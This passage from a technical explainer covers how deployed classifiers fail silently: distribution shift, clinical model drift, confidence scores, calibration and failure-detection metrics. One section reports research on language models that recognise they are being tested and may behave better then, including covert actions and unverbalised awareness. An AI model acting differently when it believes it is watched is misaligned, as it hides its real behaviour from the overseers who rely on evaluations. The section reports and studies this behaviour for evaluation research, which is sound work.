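Recht and colleagues also described a simple model of how a shift could produce such a regular pattern. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, and the chance of an error depends on the gap between them, measured on a bell-curve scale. If the new images were harder by half a unit on average, a classifier's error rate would rise from 20% to about 37%, or from 1% to about 3.4%. The better classifier loses fewer percentage points of accuracy, but its error rate grows by a larger factor. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. Still, a small loss of accuracy at the crossing could increase the error rate there by a large factor.

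The way researchers selected test images had a large effect on measured accuracy. They made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled images, using different rules about how many workers had to recognize the category. On average, 73%, 85% and 93% of workers did so in the three sets. Models' average accuracy differed from that on the original test by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 percentage points respectively.

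The set with the 73% average was meant to match the original images, which averaged 71% when the same researchers measured them. By that measure, its images should have been no harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of the discrepancy to noise. With only about ten workers per image, some hard images get a high score by luck. A high score was more likely to be luck for the new images, which came from an unscreened pool with many hard images, than for the original images, which had already been screened.

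Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 workers per image. The workers recognized the category 85.2% of the time in the original images and 80.7% in the supposedly matched ones. After correcting for this bias, the researchers estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

Reweighting has the same weakness whenever someone has to estimate which group a case belongs to. The developers at the crossing can read the time of day from a clock, but they might judge visibility by glancing at each image. In one of Engstrom and colleagues' simplified examples, matching on ten noisy judgements per image produces a set in which 71% of the images follow the intended distribution and 29% still follow the unscreened pool. More judgements per image reduce the bias but never fully remove it.

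### The sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system.

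Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than the developer had reported (0.5 is no better than guessing). At an alert level of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics from clinicians in time.

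Some of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In a University of Michigan news release, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Reweighting Epic's results by age or ward couldn't have removed that part of the gap, because the same patient record could count as sepsis under one definition but not the other.

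*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs for this first version also varied between external validations, from 0.47 to 0.83. A buyer who knew only one of those figures would have had little idea what to expect at another hospital.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that each hospital system can adjust using its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed its performance after installation through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used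 Emory's threshold.

The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, an exclusion the developer recommended. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there. The exclusion makes sense for judging scores that the model is meant to produce, but a hospital that wants to know what share of its sepsis patients will get a timely alert needs the lower figure.

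The result also depends on what counts as one case. At Michigan, 13% of the visits with an alert involved sepsis. When the researchers counted individual scores instead, only about 2% of those above the alert level were followed by sepsis within four hours.

### Other results from deployment

Software that detects bleeding in brain scans also performs worse in use than in testing. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that commercial systems detected a share of bleeds 7.7 percentage points lower in clinical use than in validation studies, a relative fall of 8.1%. That works out to about 5% of bleeds missed in validation and nearly 13% in clinical use. For epidural bleeds, which lie between the skull and the brain's outer covering, the fall was 13.4 percentage points. Because the meta-analysis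 compares results from different studies, differences in patients and scanners may account for part of the gap.

One can also follow the same system over time. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracked four AI systems in a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, during which the models and their alert levels stayed the same.

| System | AUC in validation | AUC after the first six months of use | Calibration slope in validation | Calibration slope after the first six months |
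|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B, sepsis risk | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C, diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D, risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 means the stated risks vary as much as the real ones. A slope below 1 means the stated risks are too extreme. In systems A and B, the slope fell within the first six months, while the AUC hardly changed. A hospital that watched only the AUC would have noticed the problem late.

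The decline was associated much more consistently with more missing inputs and longer data delays than with changes in the patient population. Staff can measure missing inputs immediately, but the true outcomes for system C took two to eight weeks to arrive. These are associations in four anonymized systems, and the change in system C's AUC is small enough to be chance. Missing inputs are a useful warning, but the hospital can't determine the new error rate from them.

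### Estimating the error rate without labels

Several methods estimate the error rate in use from unlabelled cases. The simplest takes the average of 1 minus the confidence score, which equals the error rate if the scores are calibrated. But scores calibrated on the test set may not stay calibrated after a shift in the data.

A refinement, average thresholded confidence, replaces the average with a count. The developers choose a cut-off so that the share of test images scoring below it equals the test error rate. At the crossing, 20 of the 2,000 test images would score below the cut-off. If 300 of 10,000 new images score below it, the estimated error rate is 3.0%. The cut-off is used only for counting and is separate from the threshold for flagging. The images that score below it don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong.

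The method requires the share of low scores to change in step with the error rate. Suppose 15 of the 20 low-scoring test images show daytime scenes and 5 show night scenes. The shares of low scores are then 0.8% by day and 2.5% at night. For an even mix of day and night images, the method estimates an error rate of 1.7%, although the true rate is 3.0%. The estimate misses nearly half of the errors after the shift, even though it matched the error rate on the test set exactly.

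Another method compares two classifiers, for example two copies trained with different random seeds. With only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. If both have error rate e and are wrong together on a share b of cases, then:

Disagreement rate = 2(e − b), so e = half the disagreement rate + b

The disagreement rate equals the error rate only if the two classifiers share half of their errors. The old and new versions of the crossing classifier disagreed on 10 of the 2,000 images but averaged 16 errors each. The developers could correct for this by multiplying future disagreements by 1.6, but that assumes the proportion of shared errors stays the same. If snow hides a white van from both versions, both will output "clear" and the disagreement rate won't rise.

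No method of this kind can work for every shift. Suppose 2% of winter images contain a dark shape on the tracks and the classifier outputs "clear" for all of them. The classifier is right if the shapes are shadows, but if they are cars, its error rate is two percentage points higher. The images, confidence scores and disagreements are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only those must give the same estimate for both, and at least one estimate will be wrong. An assumption about the shift can rule out one of the cases, but the unlabelled images can't show whether the assumption is true. Labelling a random sample of images from use removes the need for such an assumption, which is why audits during operation are still necessary.

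### Updating estimates by situation

Developers who have labels for data from use can keep a separate estimate for each set of conditions and update it as evidence arrives. The framework in *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) does this by dividing the intended conditions of use into situations, such as "rainy, night", and counting successes and failures in each. The evidence can come from shadow mode, in which the model runs alongside the real system without controlling anything.

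For r successes and s failures, with no other information about the situation, the estimated success rate is:

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

The estimated error rate is the mean of the Beta distribution obtained from a uniform prior. The framework gives it an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2), which shrinks as the number of cases, r + s, grows. At the crossing, 11 errors in 200 night images give an estimated error rate of 12/202, or 5.9%. If the next 400 night images contained 10 errors, the estimate would fall to 22/602, or 3.7%, and the daytime estimate would not change. If it is unclear which situation applies, the system splits the evidence between them, so an error at dusk might add 0.8 to the daytime error count and 0.2 to the night count.

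The framework calculates an overall error rate by weighting the error rate in each situation by how often that situation occurs, as in the weighted sum for day and night. It also accounts for uncertainty in both the error rates and the weights.

Herd and colleagues tried this on a detector that finds people in images from car cameras. Across all conditions pooled together, the detector found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, a success rate of 65.3%. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22, which gave an estimated success rate of 25%. The framework's overall estimate was also 65.3%, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled count, partly because some situations had so little data.

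In fog, there were 5 successes among 22 people. If the cases are independent, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the success rate runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the pooled rate. Independence is doubtful, since several of the 22 people may appear in the same image. The result has been treated mainly as a reason to collect more data, but restricting use in fog seems wise before anyone does so.

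The framework is less informative when there is very little evidence. The test data contained one truck on a foggy night. The detector missed it, but the formula gives a success rate of 33%, mostly because of the prior. Defining situations more finely makes such cases more common, because ten conditions with two values each produce 1,024 situations. Misidentifying the situation pulls the estimates towards each other, so a bad situation looks closer to average. The framework also weights old and new evidence equally, and its overall figure leaves out situations that nobody has defined or encountered.

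### Language models that recognize a test

A language model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness". If it behaves better as a result, the measured rate of bad behaviour will be lower than the rate in use.

The measured rate at which models recognize tests depends heavily on the method. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's results for two Anthropic models. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, the detection rate rose from 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the rate at which they mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognized fewer tests.

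In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six models with public parameters 1,000 prompts each from an honesty test and sampled three answers per prompt. They used another language model to check the answers for signs of awareness of being tested. Such signs appeared in 0.17% to 6.10% of answers, depending on the model, but nearly all were weak or ambiguous. Clear cases made up at most 0.2%.

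The researchers also measured the average difference between a model's internal activity on prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and on matching prompts about a real user. In every model, this difference helped to separate test prompts from real conversations, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, but it hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. It may partly reflect prompt style, since benchmark questions read differently from ordinary conversations.

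None of these rates measures a change in behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether a model's thoughts about being tested change what it does. In one study, adding such thoughts to a model's reasoning or removing them changed how often it took covert actions. In another, on open-weight reasoning models, similar edits had at most small effects on the answers.

The weighted sum gives an idea of what is at stake. Let a be the share of tests that the model recognizes, q₁ the rate of bad behaviour on those tests, and q₀ the rate on the others:

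Measured rate = a × q₁ + (1 − a) × q₀

Suppose a model recognizes 45.5% of tests and never behaves badly on those. If the recognized tests are otherwise like the rest, the rate of bad behavior without recognition is the measured rate divided by 0.545, or about 1.8 times as high, which is a tolerable correction. But the tests most likely to elicit bad behavior may also be the easiest to recognize. If the model would behave badly on 10% of the tests if it didn't recognize them, but it recognizes all of those, the measured rate could be zero.

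To do better, evaluators would need to know which individual tests the model recognized. Asking it afterwards doesn't settle this, because the model may recognize the test only once it is asked. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning this recognition in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for predicting the symbol from the model's internal activity, but none consistently beat chance. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

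## Why models do not recognise their own wrong predictions

At the crossing, 6 of the 20 wrong predictions had confidence scores high enough to pass the threshold. A neural network computes its confidence from the same internal numbers as its answer, so whatever makes the answer wrong can also make the confidence high.

### From features to a confidence score

A neural network turns an image into a list of features, numbers that measure how strongly certain patterns appear in it. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight for each class and adds up the results, which gives one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

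Probability of class k = exp(z_k)/(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the confidence score.

Suppose a version of the crossing classifier has three classes, "clear", "vehicle" and "person", and an image of an empty crossing produces logits of 6, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 407.1. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%.

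Suppose a lorry with a plain grey side is standing on the tracks. The "clear" logit is twice the strength of a feature that responds to unbroken road surface, and the lorry's side also triggers this feature. The lorry's faint outline gives "vehicle" a logit of 1.

| Strength of the road-surface feature | Logits (clear, vehicle, person) | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Vehicle | 57.6% |
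| 0.5 | 1, 1, 0 | Tie | 42.2% |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | Clear | 66.5% |
| 2 | 4, 1, 0 | Clear | 93.6% |
| 3 | 6, 1, 0 | Clear | 99.1% |

Confidence is lowest where the answer changes from "vehicle" to "clear". A confidence threshold therefore catches the mistake if the lorry looks slightly like road, but not if it looks very much like road. In the last row, the lorry has the same logits as the empty crossing. If its features are also the same, any score computed from those features will be the same for both images. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, call this problem feature overlap.

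### Why training raises confidence

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled class. The prediction is already right at p = 90%, where the loss is 0.105, but the loss falls further to 0.010 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can therefore still reduce the loss by raising its confidence, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*.

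Larger weights in the last layer can make a model more confident without changing its answers. Doubling them, for example, turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 4, 2 and 0, which raises the confidence from 66.5% to 86.7%. It also raises the confidence of wrong answers on new images.

Guo and colleagues saw this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Late in training, its loss on test images got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Developers who pick the most accurate version may therefore pick an overconfident one. In two networks of this design, confidence and accuracy differed by 13 and 17 percentage points on average. Deeper and wider networks tended to have larger gaps, as did networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, though the researchers didn't claim to have shown the cause. Their networks date from 2017 or earlier,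 so the gap may be different in newer designs.

### Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases

Researchers usually call uncertainty in ambiguous cases aleatoric, because it comes from chance, and uncertainty in unfamiliar cases epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge.

Suppose the crossing camera takes 100 dusk images with a dark patch on the tracks, and the patch is a shadow in 93 of them and a car in 7. If nothing in the images distinguishes the two, the best possible classifier gives "clear" a probability of 93% every time, and the system can catch the 7 wrong predictions only by flagging all 100 images. The 200 flagged images in the original test could be of this kind, since the classifier was right on 93% of them. In that case, a better confidence score couldn't remove the 186 false alarms. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that aleatoric uncertainty can shrink when the model gets additional measurements,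 so adding a thermal camera might remove some of them.

A network can learn to give sensible probabilities for ambiguous images, because the training set contains both outcomes and the average loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each occurs. The training data does not determine what the probabilities should be for unfamiliar images, so high-confidence errors are more likely to come from unfamiliar images than from ambiguous ones.

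*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more concepts than two words can cover. One common definition of epistemic uncertainty is the part of uncertainty that more data can remove, but whether more data can remove it depends on where the data come from.

### Missing and mislabelled subtypes

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a simple counterexample to that definition. Every training case is of type 0, and its label is a coin flip. A hidden fact determines the label of every type 1 case but has no effect on type 0. A million more type 0 cases would reveal nothing about type 1, but a single labelled type 1 case would reveal how all type 1 cases are labelled.

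At the crossing, type 1 might be a low trailer that never appeared in the training images. If the camera's location rules out such trailers, collecting more images there won't help. If trailers appear in 1 image in 50,000, another 2,000 random images have a 4% chance of including one. Young shows that the amount of ordinary data needed is inversely proportional to the share of the missing type. Photographing trailers on purpose would be much more efficient. Even then, the network may not learn to recognise them if other objects heavily outnumber them in the training images. Mohseni and colleagues list this imbalance as another source of errors on rare objects.

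Training several networks separately and checking whether they disagree may not reveal the gap either. Young proves that under one kind of training, the networks converge on the same output even though the uncertainty remains. Under another, their disagreement reflects their random starting weights. These theoretical results apply to idealized training and don't show how often real networks agree on a mistake.

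The effect of wrong labels depends on whether they are random. If people label a random 10% of trailer images "clear", the loss is lowest when the network gives "vehicle" a probability of 90%, so its answer is still right but somewhat less confident. If people label every trailer image "clear", the loss is lowest when the network gives "clear" a probability close to 100%. A calibration check won't reveal this mistake if the same people label the test images.

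### Confidence far from the training data

Many image classifiers use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) used this fact in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

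Hein and colleagues multiply an input by a growing factor α. Beyond some value of α, the scaled input stays in a single region, so each logit becomes a constant plus a multiple of α. Suppose the three logits there are 0.5α + 1, 0.2α + 2 and 0. At α = 10 they are 6, 4 and 0, and the confidence is 87.9%. At α = 20 they are 11, 6 and 0, and the confidence is 99.3%. The gap between the top two logits keeps growing with α, so the confidence approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the weights.

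This doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness, so α can't grow forever. Hein and colleagues trained their network to give low confidence on images of random noise, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class prevents the problem.

In practice, softmax confidence is often lower on unfamiliar pictures. Pearce and colleagues attribute this to the features a network learns, which respond to whatever distinguishes the training classes. An unrelated picture usually contains little of that, so the features respond weakly and the logits are close together, which lowers the confidence.

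The researchers tested networks, each trained on one of five image datasets, including handwritten digits and clothing, and measured how well a softmax-based score separated images in that dataset from those in the other four. The average AUC was 88.4%, 11.6 points short of perfect. They attributed 4.2 points of the shortfall mainly to unfamiliar images that landed in high-confidence regions, and 7.4 points to feature overlap. The second figure is the part their best alternative score left unexplained, so it depends on how good that score was. Still, the result suggests that the growth in confidence far from the training data isn't the main problem for photographs. Overlap could easily be worse at the crossing, because an unfamiliar trailer looks much more like the training images than a shoe looks like a handwritten digit.

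### Directions that barely change the score

Shin and Kim argue that the softmax score also discards information that the features contain. Their main example is ViT-B/16, an image classifier with 768 features. Its confidence is a single number, and for any given image, one direction of change in the features raises it fastest. Small changes in the 767 independent directions at right angles to that one leave the confidence almost unchanged.

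In the three-class classifier, for example, an image with logits of 6, 1 and 0 gets a confidence of 99.1% for "clear", and so does an image with logits of 6, 1.2 and −0.92. The second image contains more evidence of a vehicle and less of a person, but the two changes cancel out in the softmax sum.

*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes feature changes that leave the softmax output exactly the same, either because they affect no logit or because they add the same amount to every logit. In a two-class network, confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, so a network with 768 features normally has 767 independent directions in which a change of any size leaves confidence the same. With three or more classes, the direction that affects confidence varies from image to image, so the argument that only one direction matters holds only for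 small changes.

A model can lose information after its last layer as well as in that layer's weights. ViT-B/16 has 768 features and 1,000 classes, so its logits can preserve everything in the features. The softmax score then loses information by reducing the 1,000 logits to one number.

Shin and Kim say their argument gives only a necessary condition for a better signal. A second signal can add something only if it varies in directions that the softmax score misses, but many of those directions may have nothing to do with errors (one might reflect the colour of the sky). The figure of 767 would be the same for any smooth score that reduces 768 features to one number, however good, so it isn't evidence that the softmax score is unusually poor. Shin and Kim therefore had to find the useful directions by experiment, and they found that much of what existing feature-based scores measure duplicates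 the softmax score. They also acknowledge that their method can't catch an image whose features are entirely typical of the wrong class, as with the grey lorry.

### Calibration and ranking quality

Calibration and ranking quality are two properties of confidence scores that are easy to confuse. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be right. Ranking quality depends only on whether wrong predictions get lower scores than right ones.

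A classifier that is wrong on 1% of images and always reports 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But because every image has the same score, any threshold up to 99% leaves every error unflagged, and any higher threshold flags every image. A classifier that reports 60% for every right prediction and 55% for every wrong one is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 58% would catch all its errors with no false alarms.

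Calibration is useful for predicting how many errors the threshold will miss:

Expected silent failures = sum of (1 − confidence score) over the accepted predictions

If the 1,800 accepted images at the crossing have a mean confidence of 99.67%, the expected number of errors among them is 1,800 × 0.33%, or about 6. If the 200 flagged images have a mean confidence of 93%, the expected number is about 14. Both figures match the test results.

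The calculation requires the scores to be calibrated among the accepted predictions, which a good overall average doesn't guarantee. Suppose the mean confidence were 99.9% on the accepted images and 90.9% on the flagged ones. The overall mean would still be 99.0%, equal to the classifier's accuracy, but the expected number of silent failures would be 1.8 instead of 6.

Checking calibration at the highest confidence levels also takes a lot of labelled data. With 6 errors among 1,800 accepted images, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the error rate runs from about 0.12% to 0.72%, so a mean confidence of either 99.8% or 99.4% would be consistent with the result. A large comparison from 2019, cited in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), found that calibration gets worse under distribution shift.

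### Temperature scaling

The standard way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying softmax. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled images not used in training. With T = 2, logits of 6, 1 and 0 become 3, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 99.1% to 88.3%. The largest logit stays the largest, so the prediction doesn't change. In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy in one 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

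With two classes, temperature scaling can't change the order of the scores. If d is the difference between the larger and the smaller logit, then:

Confidence = 1/(1 + exp(−d/T))

For any fixed temperature T, a larger d gives a higher confidence, so an image with d = 6 always ranks above one with d = 4. Their confidence scores are 99.8% and 98.2% at T = 1, and 95.3% and 88.1% at T = 2. More generally, *Classifier Calibration* (2021) proves that no strictly increasing adjustment of a score can change its AUC. If the railway flags the 200 lowest-scoring images, it will flag the same 200 after temperature scaling and miss the same 6 errors.

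With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the order in which predictions rank by confidence, because confidence also depends on how many other classes have high logits. An image with logits of 3, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 90.9%, and one with logits of 2, 0 and −10 has 88.1%. At T = 2 these become 69.1% and 73.0%, so the second image ranks higher. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes such changes as rare in practice. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) report that temperature scaling consistently improved calibration in three network designs on CIFAR-100 but hardly improved the choice of which predictions to accept. They argue that a substantially better ranking requires new information, for example from the network's features or from several networks combined.

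Some calibration methods can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning sorts scores into a few ranges and replaces every score in a range with the same value. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it for flagging, because the system must then choose at random among images with the same score.

Temperature scaling does affect which images the system flags if the threshold is a fixed probability. With a threshold of 95%, the system accepts the two-class image with d = 4 at T = 1 but flags it at T = 2. This matters if the railway sets its threshold from the costs of errors and flags, as in Chow's rule, because overconfident scores would then let through more errors than the railway intended.

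## How to measure and limit silent failures

Developers can still reduce a classifier's silent failures after training it. They can always raise the confidence threshold to flag more images, but most of the extra flags are false alarms. They can also look for a confidence score that ranks wrong predictions lower than the softmax score does. Such a score would add almost no work for the railway, but good ones are hard to find.

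### What the detectors compute

Detectors differ in how they compute the confidence score. The simplest one takes the highest softmax probability and ignores the rest. Entropy uses all of them:

Entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

A prediction with class probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% has an entropy of 0.67, while one with 60%, 20% and 20% has an entropy of 0.95. The second therefore counts as more doubtful, although both have the same top score. With only two classes, entropy ranks predictions the same way as the top softmax score, so it would flag the same images in a choice between "clear" and "not clear".

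Rounding can also make the softmax score fail. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so 99.999999% can become exactly 100%, and all predictions rounded to 100% tie. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) found that with 32-bit numbers, rounding affected 82% of the scores from one very accurate image classifier. The AUC of its scores, here the probability that a right prediction scores higher than a wrong one, was 86% with 32-bit numbers and 95% with 64-bit numbers.

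Dropout switches off a random part of a network at each step of training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when the trained network makes predictions. It runs each image through the network many times (50 in Jaeger and colleagues' tests) and averages the probabilities. Suppose the network gives the label "clear" a probability of 98% on half the runs and 62% on the other half for one image, and 80% on every run for another. Both averages are 80%, but the runs disagree only about the first image. Mutual information measures this disagreement as the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual runs, which is 0.12 for the first image and zero for the second.

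Jaeger and colleagues found that mutual information had no special advantage in detecting errors on unfamiliar images, although in theory it should. On artificially corrupted photographs, for example, it did slightly worse than the average entropy, which is supposed to reflect ambiguity.

An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, and its score is their average confidence or their level of agreement. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, considered ensembles very computationally demanding for large networks and tested dropout as a less demanding substitute. None of the three benchmarks described below included a full ensemble, so they don't show whether the extra training is worthwhile.

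Developers can also train a network to predict errors. ConfidNet adds a second network that estimates the probability the classifier gives to the correct class, since the correct class is unknown when the model is in use. DeepGamblers trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain and uses the probability assigned to that option as a measure of doubt. DeVries and Taylor's method trains the network to output a confidence value alongside its answer.

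Distance-based detectors compare an image's features with those of the training images. One version measures the distance to the centre of the nearest class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary (the Mahalanobis distance). Another measures the distance to the nearest training images.

CANARY, the detector that Shin and Kim propose, combines a distance with the softmax score:

1. It finds the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and removes them. These directions mostly separate the classes, which the softmax score already reflects.
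2. From what remains of a new image's features, it measures the distance to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class.
3. It converts this distance into s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images that lie at least as far out. It converts the softmax score in the same way into s_m, the share with equal or lower scores.
4. It combines the two shares with a weight w, chosen on ordinary images without any shift:

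Combined score = w × ln(s_m) + (1 − w) × ln(s_r)

With w = 0.9, an image with s_m = 40% and s_r = 2% scores −1.22, and one with s_m = 30% and s_r = 50% scores −1.15. The first image ranks lower despite its higher softmax score (s_m) because its features are unusual for the predicted class.

### The risk-coverage curve

To compare detectors, researchers rank the test predictions by score and count the errors at each possible threshold. Suppose a test has ten predictions, and the third and ninth most confident are wrong.

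| Predictions accepted | Last one added | Silent failures | Selective risk | Silent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Wrong | 1 | 33.3% | 10% |
| 4 | Right | 1 | 25.0% | 10% |
| 5 | Right | 1 | 20.0% | 10% |
| 6 | Right | 1 | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | Right | 1 | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | Right | 1 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 9 | Wrong | 2 | 22.2% | 20% |
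| 10 | Right | 2 | 20.0% | 20% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk (silent failures divided by accepted predictions) against coverage. Selective risk can rise or fall as coverage grows. For example, if a stricter threshold cuts the accepted predictions from eight to three but one silent failure remains, selective risk rises from 12.5% to 33.3%. The silent failure rate, however, cannot rise when the threshold becomes stricter.

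Researchers usually want a single number for the whole curve. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, which is 16.4% in the example. AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, is the average silent failure rate, here 10.0%. (Some software interpolates between the points, which changes the values noticeably only in very small tests.)

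### Why AURC can favour a worse ranking

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure for detectors. Two years later Traub and colleagues, a group that included three of the same four researchers, argued against it because it gives too much weight to the most confident errors. In a test with N predictions, an error at rank t adds the following amounts:

To AURC: (1/N) × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N)

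To AUGRC: (N − t + 1)/N²

(The second formula in the paper's appendix has N − t − 1, apparently by mistake, since the terms in the sum give N − t + 1.) In a test with 2,000 images, an error on the most confident prediction adds about 12 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

AURC can therefore make the worse of two rankings look better. Suppose two detectors each rank ten predictions, two of them wrong, from most to least confident. Detector A ranks the errors first and tenth, and detector B ranks them fourth and fifth. A right prediction outranks a wrong one in 8 of 16 pairs with A and in 6 of 16 with B, so A has the better ranking. Lower scores are better on both AUGRC and AURC. AUGRC is 11% for A and 13% for B, which matches that order, but AURC is 30.3% for A and 19.4% for B.

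The extra weight on confident errors comes from averaging over thresholds that accept almost nothing, where one error among a few accepted predictions produces a very large selective risk. This weight may seem desirable for safety, because a threshold is least likely to catch confident errors, but a railway that wants to accept 90% of images would not use those thresholds. It would have one silent failure with A and two with B. Traub and colleagues' objection is convincing for comparing detectors in general, but for a single installation, the silent failure rate at the intended threshold is more useful than either average.

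AUGRC also has a simple relation to accuracy and ranking quality. If e is the error rate and A the AUC of the confidence score, then for a large test:

AUGRC = (1 − A) × e × (1 − e) + e²/2

At the crossing, where the error rate e is 1%, AUGRC would be 0.5% with a random confidence score, about 0.10% with a score whose AUC is 90%, and 0.005% with a perfect score. Improving either the classifier or the score's ranking of predictions always lowers AUGRC.

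Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six image datasets. On five of them, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which scores came in the top three. In one such reversal, on CIFAR-10, the detector with the higher accuracy and the better ranking had the worse AURC because of a handful of its 446 errors. The images behind these errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC can make a good detector look bad because of faults in the test data.

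### Benchmarks under shift

Before Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, researchers in separate fields had developed detectors with the same stated purpose but rarely compared them. Most tests used either images similar to the training data or images from entirely new categories. The benchmark used six image datasets and added cases between these extremes, including images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths and images of unfamiliar subtypes of known categories.

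The benchmark also measured the classifier and the detector together, using the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. Some detectors change how the classifier trains, and a detector that causes many extra errors can still get a good AUC if those errors are easy to spot. For example, ConfidNet had a better AUC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and had the lower AURC.

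The table gives AURC for five scores with conventional image networks. Lower is better.

| Score | Wildlife cameras | Wildlife cameras, shifted | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | Tissue slides | Tissue slides, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax score | 6.2% | 7.0% | 0.56% | 9.3% | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| Softmax averaged over dropout | 5.3% | 6.6% | 0.52% | 8.1% | 0.7% | 15.1% |
| ConfidNet | 14.3% | 14.4% | 0.53% | 8.9% | 0.5% | 13.2% |
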